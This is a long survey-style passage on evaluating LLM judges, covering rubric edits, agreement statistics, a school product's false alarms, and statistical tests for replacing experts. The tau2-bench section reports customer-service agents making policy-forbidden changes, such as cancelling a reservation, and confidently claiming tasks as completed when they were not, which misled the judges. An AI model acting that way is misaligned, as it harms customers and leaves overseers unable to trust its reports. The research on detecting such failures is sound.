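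A rubric that works for one judge may not work for another. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, all now old, wrote rubrics for several tasks. Other models then applied the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had written.

For replies in everyday conversations, the models agreed well when they used Llama's rubric, with intraclass correlations of 0.73 to 0.81. Agreement was less consistent with GPT-4o's rubric, at 0.40 to 0.78. For summaries of biomedical papers, no criterion in either rubric reached 0.20. Llama had written a "coherence" criterion for both tasks, and agreement on it was 0.79 for conversations but 0.05 for biomedical summaries.

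Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". That may be true, but the biomedical result could have more to do with the task than with who wrote the rubric. Even with the human-written rubric, the models' scores for biomedical summaries had correlations of only −0.09 to 0.30 with human scores, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for conversations. Models that can't tell whether a summary is medically accurate will probably disagree whichever rubric they use.

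### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. The CalibratedRubric method discards such criteria. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested rewriting them instead. They fixed their main hypotheses and tests in advance.

Five LLM judges scored 400 news summaries, 1,000 HealthBench cases and 360 replies in conversations, all of which people had already graded. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

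Opus 5.5 also acted as the editor. It first split the rubrics for summaries and conversations into short clauses, while each of HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria counted as one clause. The judges applied the clauses to a fifth of the material, and Han and Kim counted how often each pair of judges disagreed. The editor then saw the disputed answers and the judges' reasons, and rewrote the most disputed clauses, 23 in all. Where possible, each new version came with examples on which all five judges had agreed. The editing did not use human grades.

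Adding examples might improve almost any rubric, so as a control, Han and Kim had the same editor rewrite 23 other clauses in the same way. They also tested the original rubrics, the split rubrics before any rewriting, a single rewrite of each rubric without information about disputes, and an existing judging prompt.

The table shows the results on the remaining material. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for the summaries, macro F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for the conversations, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

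| Rubric | Summaries: judges | Summaries: experts | HealthBench: judges | HealthBench: physicians | Conversations: judges | Conversations: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Existing judging prompt | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| Single rewrite | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |
| Split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
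| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |

On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), while rewriting other clauses had almost no effect. Rewriting the disputed clauses did not detectably change the judges' agreement with the experts (a change of −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021).

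On HealthBench, agreement among judges fell by 0.012 and agreement with physicians by 0.023, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. This was a weak test, because the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the cases. In the conversations, agreement among judges rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set as the smallest meaningful effect, and agreement with people rose by 0.005.

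The control also had higher agreement with people than the main method in all three datasets. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that resolving disputes increases judges' agreement with people.

Han and Kim's convincing explanation is that the editor can't know which reading of an unclear clause the human graders had in mind. If the kidney clinic's rubric says "avoids high-potassium ingredients", and the judges disagree about whether a salt substitute counts as an ingredient, the editor could settle the matter by writing that seasonings don't count. The judges would then all agree, but they would be passing the dangerous recipes.

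Some unclear wording can be fixed without asking anyone what it means. One HealthBench criterion is met only if an answer does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed this criterion because it had asked follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without giving an explanation. The criterion's intended meaning is clear, so plainer wording should help, but the procedure didn't select it for rewriting.

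### Why consensus among judges is weak evidence

Two LLM judges can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake. Language models are trained on similar text in similar ways, so shared mistakes are likely. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured this using 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, on health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five LLM judges scored each answer. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

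| | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, which the paper classes as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level between two people. Agreement among judges is therefore not enough to show that they could replace people. On task quality, which covers requirements that a reader can verify, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of that level.

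Adding more judges helps, but only up to a point. Averaging cancels the errors that are peculiar to one judge and leaves the shared ones. If the judges are roughly interchangeable, the correlation between the average of a very large panel and one person is:

limit = (judge–person correlation) / √(judge–judge correlation)

For linguistic acceptability, this gives 0.207 / √0.356 = 0.35, which is about how well one person predicts another. A very large panel of people would reach 0.357 / √0.357 = 0.60, so the developer would miss most of the advantage of a human panel no matter how many judges they added.

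Mukherjee and colleagues go further and conclude that no number of these judges would match even one person on the two subjective criteria. Their estimate assumes that the benefit of each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor. The benefit normally shrinks more slowly, and the formula above gives 0.40 for hallucinations, slightly better than one person. Their conclusion is probably too pessimistic, though the main point about shared errors still holds.

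The gap was wider on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When LLM judges chose the better of two answers, their kappa was 0.45 with each other but 0.13 with people. This gap is hard to interpret because the dataset doesn't record how well the people agreed with each other. In the other dataset, the gap also varied by language and almost disappeared in Telugu.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example of a mistake shared by two LLM judges. A model wrote an investor pitch for a company offering private tutoring to schoolchildren in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, praising its professional presentation. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

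Song's team then had the judges write down relevant subject knowledge before scoring. Claude's output identified the regulatory problem and its score fell to 6.5, while GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7 and Gemini still gave it 9.9. The judges agreed far less because two of them had become more accurate.

Across a wider set of writing tasks, the same step raised agreement in education and academic writing but lowered it slightly in literature. Song and colleagues argue that random noise would have lowered it everywhere. The argument is reasonable, but without human scores they can't show that the new verdicts were generally better. The tutoring example is persuasive mainly because the ban is a matter of fact.

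Song and colleagues also found that judges agree much less when they don't share a rubric. When three judges each wrote their own rubrics, the average correlation between their scores was 0.24. When all three used the same five headings, such as style and structure, but wrote their own criteria under them, it was 0.62. The researchers attribute 62% of the agreement to the shared headings, apparently because the increase of 0.38 is about 62% of 0.62.

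They regard much of this agreement as artificial, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. If one judge scores grammar and another scores originality, the two should disagree about an original story full of mistakes. Giving them the same headings makes them measure the same things, which is part of a rubric's purpose.

### Edits that bring judges closer to people

Useful rubric edits tend either to give the judge information about people's standards or to make the criteria easier to apply. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of edit on two older judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They changed only the judges' rubrics, then compared the judges' scores with those people had already given using the original rubrics.

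The largest gain came from having the judge consider one criterion at a time. Experts answered yes-or-no questions about whether outputs followed their instructions. GPT-4o's Kendall's tau with the experts rose from 0.167 when it answered all the questions about an output in one call to 0.464 when it answered each in a separate call. Llama improved by almost as much. In a single call, the judges leaned heavily towards answering yes, as if an early answer influenced the later ones.

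This doesn't mean that a checklist is better than an overall score. When GPT-4o gave each output a single rating from 1 to 5, its tau with the experts' overall ratings was 0.536. Splitting the checklist into separate calls recovered most of the agreement lost by putting it all in one prompt, but the judge had to process every answer several times.

Huynh and colleagues had LLMs grade student essays using separate calls, extra context and three human-scored examples. Compared with a single call, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on all 13 qualities tested. The increase was 0.115 for word choice on one essay question but only 0.002 for content on another. Llama benefited less, and on one essay question, adding the context and examples to separate calls significantly lowered its agreement on three of five qualities.

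Examples also made little difference with the yes-or-no questions, where GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.464 to 0.471 and Llama's fell from 0.445 to 0.426. Those examples came from other tasks with different questions. The essay examples were answers to the same question the judge was grading, which probably made them more informative.

Human-scored examples also helped in Mukherjee's tests. After training and with rated examples in its prompt, the open model Sarvam-M reached a correlation of 0.18 with human ratings on the health questions, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.5. That is still low, and the researchers tried this method on only one model.

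Adding text to a rubric does not always improve agreement with people, especially when a model writes it. Han and Kim report that *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, found that concrete examples improved agreement but model-written elaboration of the criteria reduced it. Han and Kim's own single rewrite, which was not allowed to add requirements, changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

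Han and Kim sensibly suggest combining the two approaches, using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses and then a small number of human grades to settle what those clauses should mean. The kidney clinic's dietitians would have to answer a few questions about disputed cases, such as salt substitutes, instead of regrading everything. The clinic would also need to test the new rubric on its own patients' questions because, according to *When Rubrics Backfire*, an edit can pass a validation benchmark and still make a judge less accurate in another domain.

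## Judges in schools and customer service

Developers also use LLM judges to monitor live products. The judge then has to find a few bad answers among many good ones, and even a judge that agrees well with people on a benchmark can do this badly. At the education company MagicSchool, only 0.6% of the flags judges raised in one test were real problems. In a study of customer service agents, a judge gave the same verdict almost every time it was asked, but passed at least 10 of 11 forbidden actions.

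### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool makes lesson planners, writing-feedback tools and chatbots for teachers and pupils. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the 21 LLM judges that check these tools' output. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as ignoring a pupil's distress, praising weak work or stopping mid-sentence. Flags go to an analyst, who decides whether the product needs changing, but they don't block the answer.

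The analysts were getting far too many flags from the LLM judges. Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures, but a second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of those failures. On one day, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11%, only because the provider had upgraded the model behind the judge.

The second judge could also have been wrong, but a test on 2,482 invented requests, all answered by Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a similar result. The 21 judges raised 4,002 flags on these answers, and after auditing them the team considered only 24 real.

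### Why rare failures produce false alarms

A judge can be right about 99% of answers even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a judge catches 95% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 100 out of 100,000 answers are bad, the judge catches 95 of them but also flags 999 good answers. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags are correct, so its precision is 8.7%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of answers that are bad:

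precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies the formula to the same judge.

| Bad answers per 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49.0% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

*StepShield* (2026), a test of methods for detecting rogue AI agents, includes a similar calculation for a real judge. The judge caught 95.4% of the bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good ones. Because 8.1% of the cases were bad, about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only 0.1% of the cases had been bad, fewer than 2% of its alerts would have been correct.

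MagicSchool's judges gave about 52,000 verdicts in the test, and nearly 4,000 of them (7.6%) were false alarms. After the team changed the judges, an audit of the same answers confirmed 43 real failures. Even if the original judges had caught all 43, only about 1% of their alarms would have been correct.

### Repeated runs, different models and softer rubrics

The team made three changes. First, most judges now run up to three, four or five times on the same answer, and the answer fails only if it fails every run. The runs stop once the answer passes, so checking a good answer usually costs about as much as before. Second, the team chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 worked best for checking mathematics and structure.

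Third, the team softened many of the rubrics. Some now fail an answer only if the violation is unambiguous, and others only if it dominates the answer. Several checklists used to fail an answer for any single item, but the judge now considers the answer as a whole. For example, the rubric for excessive praise used to fail any answer with three praise phrases close together, including warm but useful feedback. It now requires at least five, and the praise must also visibly take the place of teaching.

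To check that the judges could still detect serious failures, the team wrote 570 severe cases, such as a chatbot that comments on a pupil's essay but ignores a disclosure of self-harm.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 answers | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real problems among the flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe cases caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

The softer rubrics probably contributed most. When the team tried three runs with the old rubrics on three of the most important judges, flags fell by only about 40%. Most of the flags came back on every run, so the judges were making the same mistakes consistently. If a judge's false alarms were random and occurred 2% of the time, all three runs would raise one only 0.0008% of the time. The reading-level judge still runs only once, but its flag rate fell from 11.28% to zero with a new rubric and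 a different model.

### What a softer rubric may hide

The perfect score on severe cases is little evidence of how well a judge detects moderate ones. The team dropped borderline cases from the set and kept a case only if several LLM judges also agreed that it was a failure. A judge could therefore stop detecting moderately bad answers and still catch all 570 cases.

The judge for shallow explanations changed the most. It flagged 1,358 of the 2,482 answers before the changes and 3 afterwards. A teacher might well consider some of those 1,358 explanations thin without considering the problem severe in any of them. Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on the team's standard, and members of the team that was relaxing that standard audited the flags. As with the EvalGen users who relaxed their rule about proper nouns, it is hard to tell whether the team corrected an overly strict criterion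 or lowered its standard.

The two audits also used different methods. The team reviewed all 88 later flags by hand but rejected some of the 4,002 earlier ones using fixed rules, so the 0.6% may be too low. The 49% depends heavily on two judges that look for cut-off or malformed answers. They raised 30 of the 88 flags and were right every time. The other 19 judges were right about 13 of their 58 flags, or 22%. That is still far higher than 0.6%, but the team tuned the judges on the same answers, so precision with real users may be lower.

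Softening is riskiest for safety, because pupils in distress may only hint at how they feel. The team counted a safety failure even if it didn't dominate the answer, but only if it was unambiguous. It also rejected versions of the safety judge that passed an answer ignoring a pupil's remark about having written a note the night before. This is sensible, but it protects only against the kinds of hint that someone thought to test for.

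MagicSchool could learn more by showing teachers a random sample of the answers that failed under the old rubrics but pass under the new ones, and asking which they would want fixed. The new system is already more useful to its analysts, because they can read 88 flags carefully and those flags contain more real problems than the original 4,002 did.

### Choosing criteria that tell chatbots apart

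After the changes, eight of MagicSchool's judges flagged none of the 2,482 answers. The company kept these judges because they are meant to catch rare failures. A team comparing two chatbots may see little use for a criterion that every answer meets.

Szymanski and colleagues observed a university team building a chatbot for teachers. The team used an LLM judge to compare the chatbot with a standard GPT model. When the teaching experts disagreed with the judge's scores, they clarified the wording of the criteria, but they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether that helped. The developers later took over the rating from the experts and met regularly to discuss which criteria separated the two models. The technical lead said, "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important."

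This makes sense for a comparison, because a criterion that both chatbots always meet adds the same number of points to both scores. But a criterion can be easy to meet and still be essential. One of the experts stressed that teachers consult them in confidence, sometimes about problems that could harm their careers. If both chatbots always handled such problems discreetly, they would get perfect scores on a confidentiality criterion, and the team might drop it. The remaining rubric would measure only the ways in which the two models differ, such as how many teaching strategies they suggest.

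The team also used patterns in the scores to guide further training. If a new version suggested more strategies but became careless with confidential details, its score on the reduced rubric would rise. Few teachers would consider that version better, even though their preferences differ, as the mathematics teachers' conflicting criteria showed.

Perfect scores may also mean that the judge is too lenient. In that case, dropping the criterion both hides an application error and creates a criteria mismatch. A team can avoid both problems by leaving such criteria out of the comparison but still checking them and having experts occasionally review the answers that pass. The technical lead's remark comes from one team, so it doesn't show how common this way of choosing criteria is.

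### Rubrics for student writing

Giving a judge the rubric that teachers use can bring its scores closer to theirs. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gives writers feedback based on a rubric. To check its scoring, they had two English writing tutors grade 96 short essays on a 100-point scale, with both tutors grading 24 of them. GPT-4.1's total scores agreed more closely with the tutors' scores when it used their rubric (quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.88) than when it didn't (0.76).

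The tutors had graded with that rubric, so a judge without it had to infer their criteria. The improvement shows that GPT-4.1 can follow a shared standard, but it doesn't show that the standard measures good writing.

The judge also agreed less with the tutors on individual criteria than on the total. The two columns use different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | Tutors with each other (alpha) | Judge with tutors (weighted kappa) |
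|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Organisation | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Language use | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Total | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Errors on different criteria can partly cancel out in a total score. This doesn't help a student who wants to know whether an essay's content is weak, because agreement is lowest on content.

A total score can mislead even when people do all the grading. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores that three students of Korean language and literature had given to 6 essays by school pupils and 24 by older language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays averaged 71.79 and the pupils' essays 53.44.

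Two criteria, spelling and a suitably formal style, accounted for 44.7% of that gap. All three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. But the totals don't show that the pupils had the highest averages for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and tied with one model for creative expression.

But the weights don't fully explain the AI essays' lead. Without spelling and style, the AI essays would still lead by about 10 points out of 85, partly because they gave more evidence for their arguments. The pupils would draw level only if the three criteria on which they led or tied counted nearly five times as much.

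The pupils' advantage in creativity and phrasing is also uncertain. The readers' average scores were fairly reliable for the total (intraclass correlation 0.82) but not for these three criteria (0.23 to 0.41). One reader rated every model's phrasing above the pupils'. The readers had also helped to write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch were by AI, and they guessed the source of each essay as they graded it. A reader who suspected AI may have given fewer points for creativity. The study included only six pupils' essays, so it can't show that pupils generally write more creatively than models, but it does show that a judge could match these readers' totals without measuring creativity.

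### Consistent verdicts on airline and retail agents

AI customer service agents can cancel bookings and change orders, so a judge has to assess what an agent did as well as what it wrote. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers and must follow a company's policy. The benchmark compares the final state of the company's database and the agent's actions with an answer key. In one conversation, an airline customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the LLM judge passed it, but the benchmark failed it.

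GPT-4.1-mini judged each of 2,160 conversations twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of conversations. A judge that passed every conversation would have been perfectly consistent and agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time. Based on the published counts, GPT-4.1-mini's kappa with the benchmark is only about 0.07. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. A statistical adjustment for such errors might correct the overall pass rate, but it would not show which reservations were wrongly cancelled.

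Repeating a judgement reveals random errors but not systematic ones. Norman and colleagues found two judges that had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured answers in one position. When Bai's team ran GPT-4.1 five times on 640 essays, its total scores agreed closely with each other (alpha 0.95) but less well with experts' scores (weighted kappa 0.68). In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited the material that judges were assessing. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit should not have mattered, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit should have mattered.

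On tau2-bench, judges seem to rely too much on what agents say they have done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents' confident statements influenced judges' verdicts. When each method flagged 10% of conversations, the strongest judge found 13% of the tasks that agents had wrongly presented as completed. A small classifier trained on the structure of the conversations found 72%, though half of its flags were false alarms.

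Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the conversations by hand, without seeing the answer key or any automatic verdict, and confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database in 11 of them. Im compared several judges with a simple rule that checks only whether a task called for a change and whether one happened. The judges in the table received full transcripts.

| | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
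|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the answer key expected none, and the rule checks the same condition. The middle column is a fairer test. It covers all 53 conversations in which the human graders thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, including those where it made a change with the wrong details. The rule caught 24 of them, far more than GPT-4.1-mini but fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

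The rule also needs one fact from the answer key for each task. Im suggests a company could supply this fact by specifying which types of request should lead to a change. That would be difficult for cancellations, which depend on the fare and the timing under the airline's policy.

GPT-5.6 Sol became much stricter when it had the policy, and it failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human graders considered entirely correct. It may have applied a different standard from the graders, who had agreed to accept a conversation if its final result complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes. A judge that counted those mistakes would fail many more conversations. The graders also found compliance hard to assess, with a kappa of only 0.31 before they settled their disagreements.

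*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a clearer case of a judge and a benchmark using different criteria. On an earlier version of the benchmark, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark does not score. Such a habit might matter to a company whose policy forbids it, even if customers do not care about it.

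## Testing whether a judge can stand in for experts

A kappa or an alignment score like EvalGen's measures how closely a judge agrees with human graders, but the developer still has to decide whether the judge is good enough to use. Researchers have designed statistical tests for making this yes-or-no decision with as few as three experts and about 100 answers. The tests are useful for ordinary answers, but a judge that makes dangerous mistakes can still pass them, and they don't check whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

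Many studies use few experts or none to check the judge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, and in 13 of them no expert checked the judge. The median number of experts was three.

### The alternative annotator test

The best-known test comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It compares the judge with one expert at a time and uses the other experts as the standard:

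1. At least three experts and the judge grade the same answers independently.
2. The researcher leaves out one expert and checks, for each answer, whether the judge or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. For yes-or-no verdicts, closeness is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict. For numerical scores, it depends on the distance from their scores.
3. The judge wins against that expert if the expert's lead is significantly smaller than a margin, written ε.
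4. The researcher repeats this for every expert. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For each answer, let d be 1 if the expert is closer to the others, −1 if the judge is closer, and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is:

t = (mean of d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of answers. A t far enough below zero means the expert's lead is smaller than the margin. Testing several experts gives the judge several chances to win by luck, so the researcher applies a correction that requires smaller p-values.

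The margin allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They found that 50 to 100 answers were usually enough with a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1.

The test holds the judge and the left-out expert to the same standard, which is a strength because judges can look better than people when the standards differ. Once He and colleagues used a matched human baseline for LLM judges of software, people did better overall than the judges on all three benchmarks.

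### Three dietitians and 100 answers

Suppose three dietitians at the kidney clinic each grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail. All three agree on 85. On the other 15, one dietitian disagrees with the other two. This is A nine times, B five times and C once. The judge agrees with the majority on all 15, but it disagrees with all three dietitians on 14 of the 85.

When the clinic leaves out A, the judge is closer to B and C on the nine answers where only A disagreed with the rest, and A is closer on the 14 where only the judge did. The other 77 answers are ties. The mean of d is (14 − 9) / 100 = 0.05, and with a margin of 0.2, t is −3.13.

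| Dietitian left out | Judge closer | Dietitian closer | Mean of d | t | p-value | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 14 | 0.05 | −3.13 | 0.001 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 14 | 0.09 | −2.57 | 0.006 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 14 | 0.13 | −1.91 | 0.030 | No |

After the correction, the judge beats all three dietitians only if its largest p-value is at most 0.027. Its largest p-value is slightly above that, but the judge still beats two of them and passes the test.

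The margin of 0.2 makes this result generous to the judge. Each dietitian represented the other two better than the judge did, and on one answer in seven the three dietitians agreed with each other but not with the judge. With a margin of 0.1, the lowest p-value would be 0.15 and the judge would not beat any of the dietitians.

The recommended margins are most lenient where human graders are most expert, because experts are expensive. This suits a researcher who wants to label thousands of texts cheaply, but it suits a clinic less well, since the harm from a wrong verdict may outweigh the savings on a dietitian's time. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin the researcher can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one consideration. They also suggest requiring more wins when the stakes are high.

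### Which judges passed

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them. No model passed on the tenth, a set of general questions from Zheng's study, where GPT-4 had looked strong in 2023. That failure may be partly due to a lack of data, since each expert had graded only about 82 items and most items had verdicts from just two experts.

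Results also varied from one criterion to another within the same dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed the tests for colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In another dataset, experts rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers on ten qualities. All six models passed the test for sensitivity but failed the tests for four other qualities. A developer who tested only an overall score would have missed these differences.

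### What a passing judge can still get wrong

The test counts every answer equally, however serious the mistake. The clinic's judge would still have passed if all 14 answers it got wrong had recommended potassium salt substitutes.

If dangerous answers are rare, a judge can miss most of them with little effect on the test result. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested LLM judges on BLiMP, a benchmark of nearly identical sentence pairs, with one sentence in each pair meant to be more acceptable. For 5.5% of the pairs, native speakers don't support the intended answer. The judges nearly always chose the intended answer, which is usually right, but they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single native speaker found 47%.

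The clinic therefore needs a separate test made up of dangerous answers. If a judge catches all n of them, the clinic can be 95% confident that the judge's miss rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% therefore takes about 60 dangerous answers. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample would need about 60,000 answers to contain that many, so the clinic would have to search for dangerous answers or write them.

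Lopsided data can also make a poor judge look good. On the news summaries that Haldar and colleagues later used, the experts gave full marks for factual consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral v3 also gave mostly full marks. On 87% of summaries, it matched the experts at least as well as a left-out expert did, while the other models did so on only about 45%. Yet across all four criteria, Mistral's scores correlated with the experts' at just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

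The test also checks only verdicts, so a judge can pass even if it rejects bad answers for the wrong reasons. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a stricter check, using answers that cite legal clauses, some of which are no longer in force. A judge gets credit only if it names the outdated clause and gives it as the reason for rejecting the answer, and it loses credit if it flags a matching answer that is correct. The clinic could do the same with pairs of recipes that differ only in the salt substitute.

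Finally, showing that a judge matches human graders proves little if those graders are unreliable. In an astronomy pilot described in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17, and every model agreed with the expert at least that well.

The choice of graders matters even when they are consistent. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that a judge beat all three human graders in the alternative annotator test, but the graders were graduate students in language processing. A similar result with students at the clinic would not show that the judge could replace a dietitian.

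A clinic with only one dietitian can use a variant of the test. The clinic treats the dietitian's verdicts as correct and checks whether the judge or a group of non-experts matches them better. If the judge does, it is better than the available substitutes, which may be a low standard.

### When different experts grade different answers

The alternative annotator test works best when a small group grades everything, but experts often have time for only a few answers each. In a study reported in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated 10 pairs. That was far too few for a separate significance test on each person, so the number of wins was uninformative.

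Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, drop the comparison with named individuals. Their test needs at least three human verdicts per answer, but it doesn't matter who gave them. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of answers and a panel of human verdicts for each. It then replaces one verdict per answer with the judge's and measures how much the panel's agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) changes:

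margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

adjusted change = agreement with the judge − agreement among people + margin

The judge passes if the adjusted change is above zero in at least 95% of the samples. This means replacing one person with the judge may increase disagreement by at most about a tenth. The allowance shrinks as people agree more and as panels grow, since one verdict matters less in a larger panel.

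The clinic's judge would fail badly by this standard. Pairs of dietitians disagree on an average of 10% of the 100 answers. If the judge replaces one randomly chosen dietitian on each answer, that figure rises to 16%, an increase of about 60%. The two tests give opposite results for the same verdicts because they allow very different losses.

Omar's team tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that had the judge reason before answering, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). Success depended mainly on the task. About 100 answers were often enough to run the test, but the researchers advise against using it when agreement among people is below 0.2.

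The test compares the judge with a typical member of the pool. If the clinic's pool contained one dietitian for every four nurses, the judge could pass by grading like a nurse. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately for each group when the groups may have different views.

### When more than one rating is defensible

These tests assume that each expert has one verdict on each answer. Sometimes an expert thinks either verdict would be reasonable, but the form allows only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing experts to choose can lead a developer to select the wrong LLM judge.

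Suppose 40 of the clinic's 100 answers are borderline. The dietitians would accept "pass" or "fail" for these, but when they have to choose, they pick "fail" to be cautious. The clinic compares two judges:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the 40 borderline answers | Fail | Pass |
| Mistakes on the 60 clear answers | 12 | 0 |
| Agreement with the dietitians' forced choices | 88% | 60% |
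| Verdicts that the dietitians consider reasonable | 88% | 100% |

With forced choices, the clinic would select X, which makes 12 real mistakes, over Y, which makes none. X looks better only because it happens to favour the same answer as the dietitians when a case is unclear.

The remedy is to let experts select every rating they consider reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option also works if experts are told to use it whenever both verdicts are defensible. The clinic can then set its own threshold, such as treating an answer as unsafe if at least a fifth of dietitians consider that verdict reasonable.

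Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity is especially subjective, so the effect may be smaller for criteria such as "mentions potassium". It is more likely to matter for "clear" or "safe", which the experts in earlier studies interpreted differently.

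Some disagreements may come from oversights, though. One dietitian may have missed a drug interaction that the other two noticed. Asking the experts for their reasons, or having them look at the disputed answers again, helps a developer distinguish an oversight from a real difference of opinion.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A developer who mainly wants to know what share of answers is good can use an imperfect judge and correct for its mistakes. The correction needs two figures from a sample that experts have also graded. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Then:

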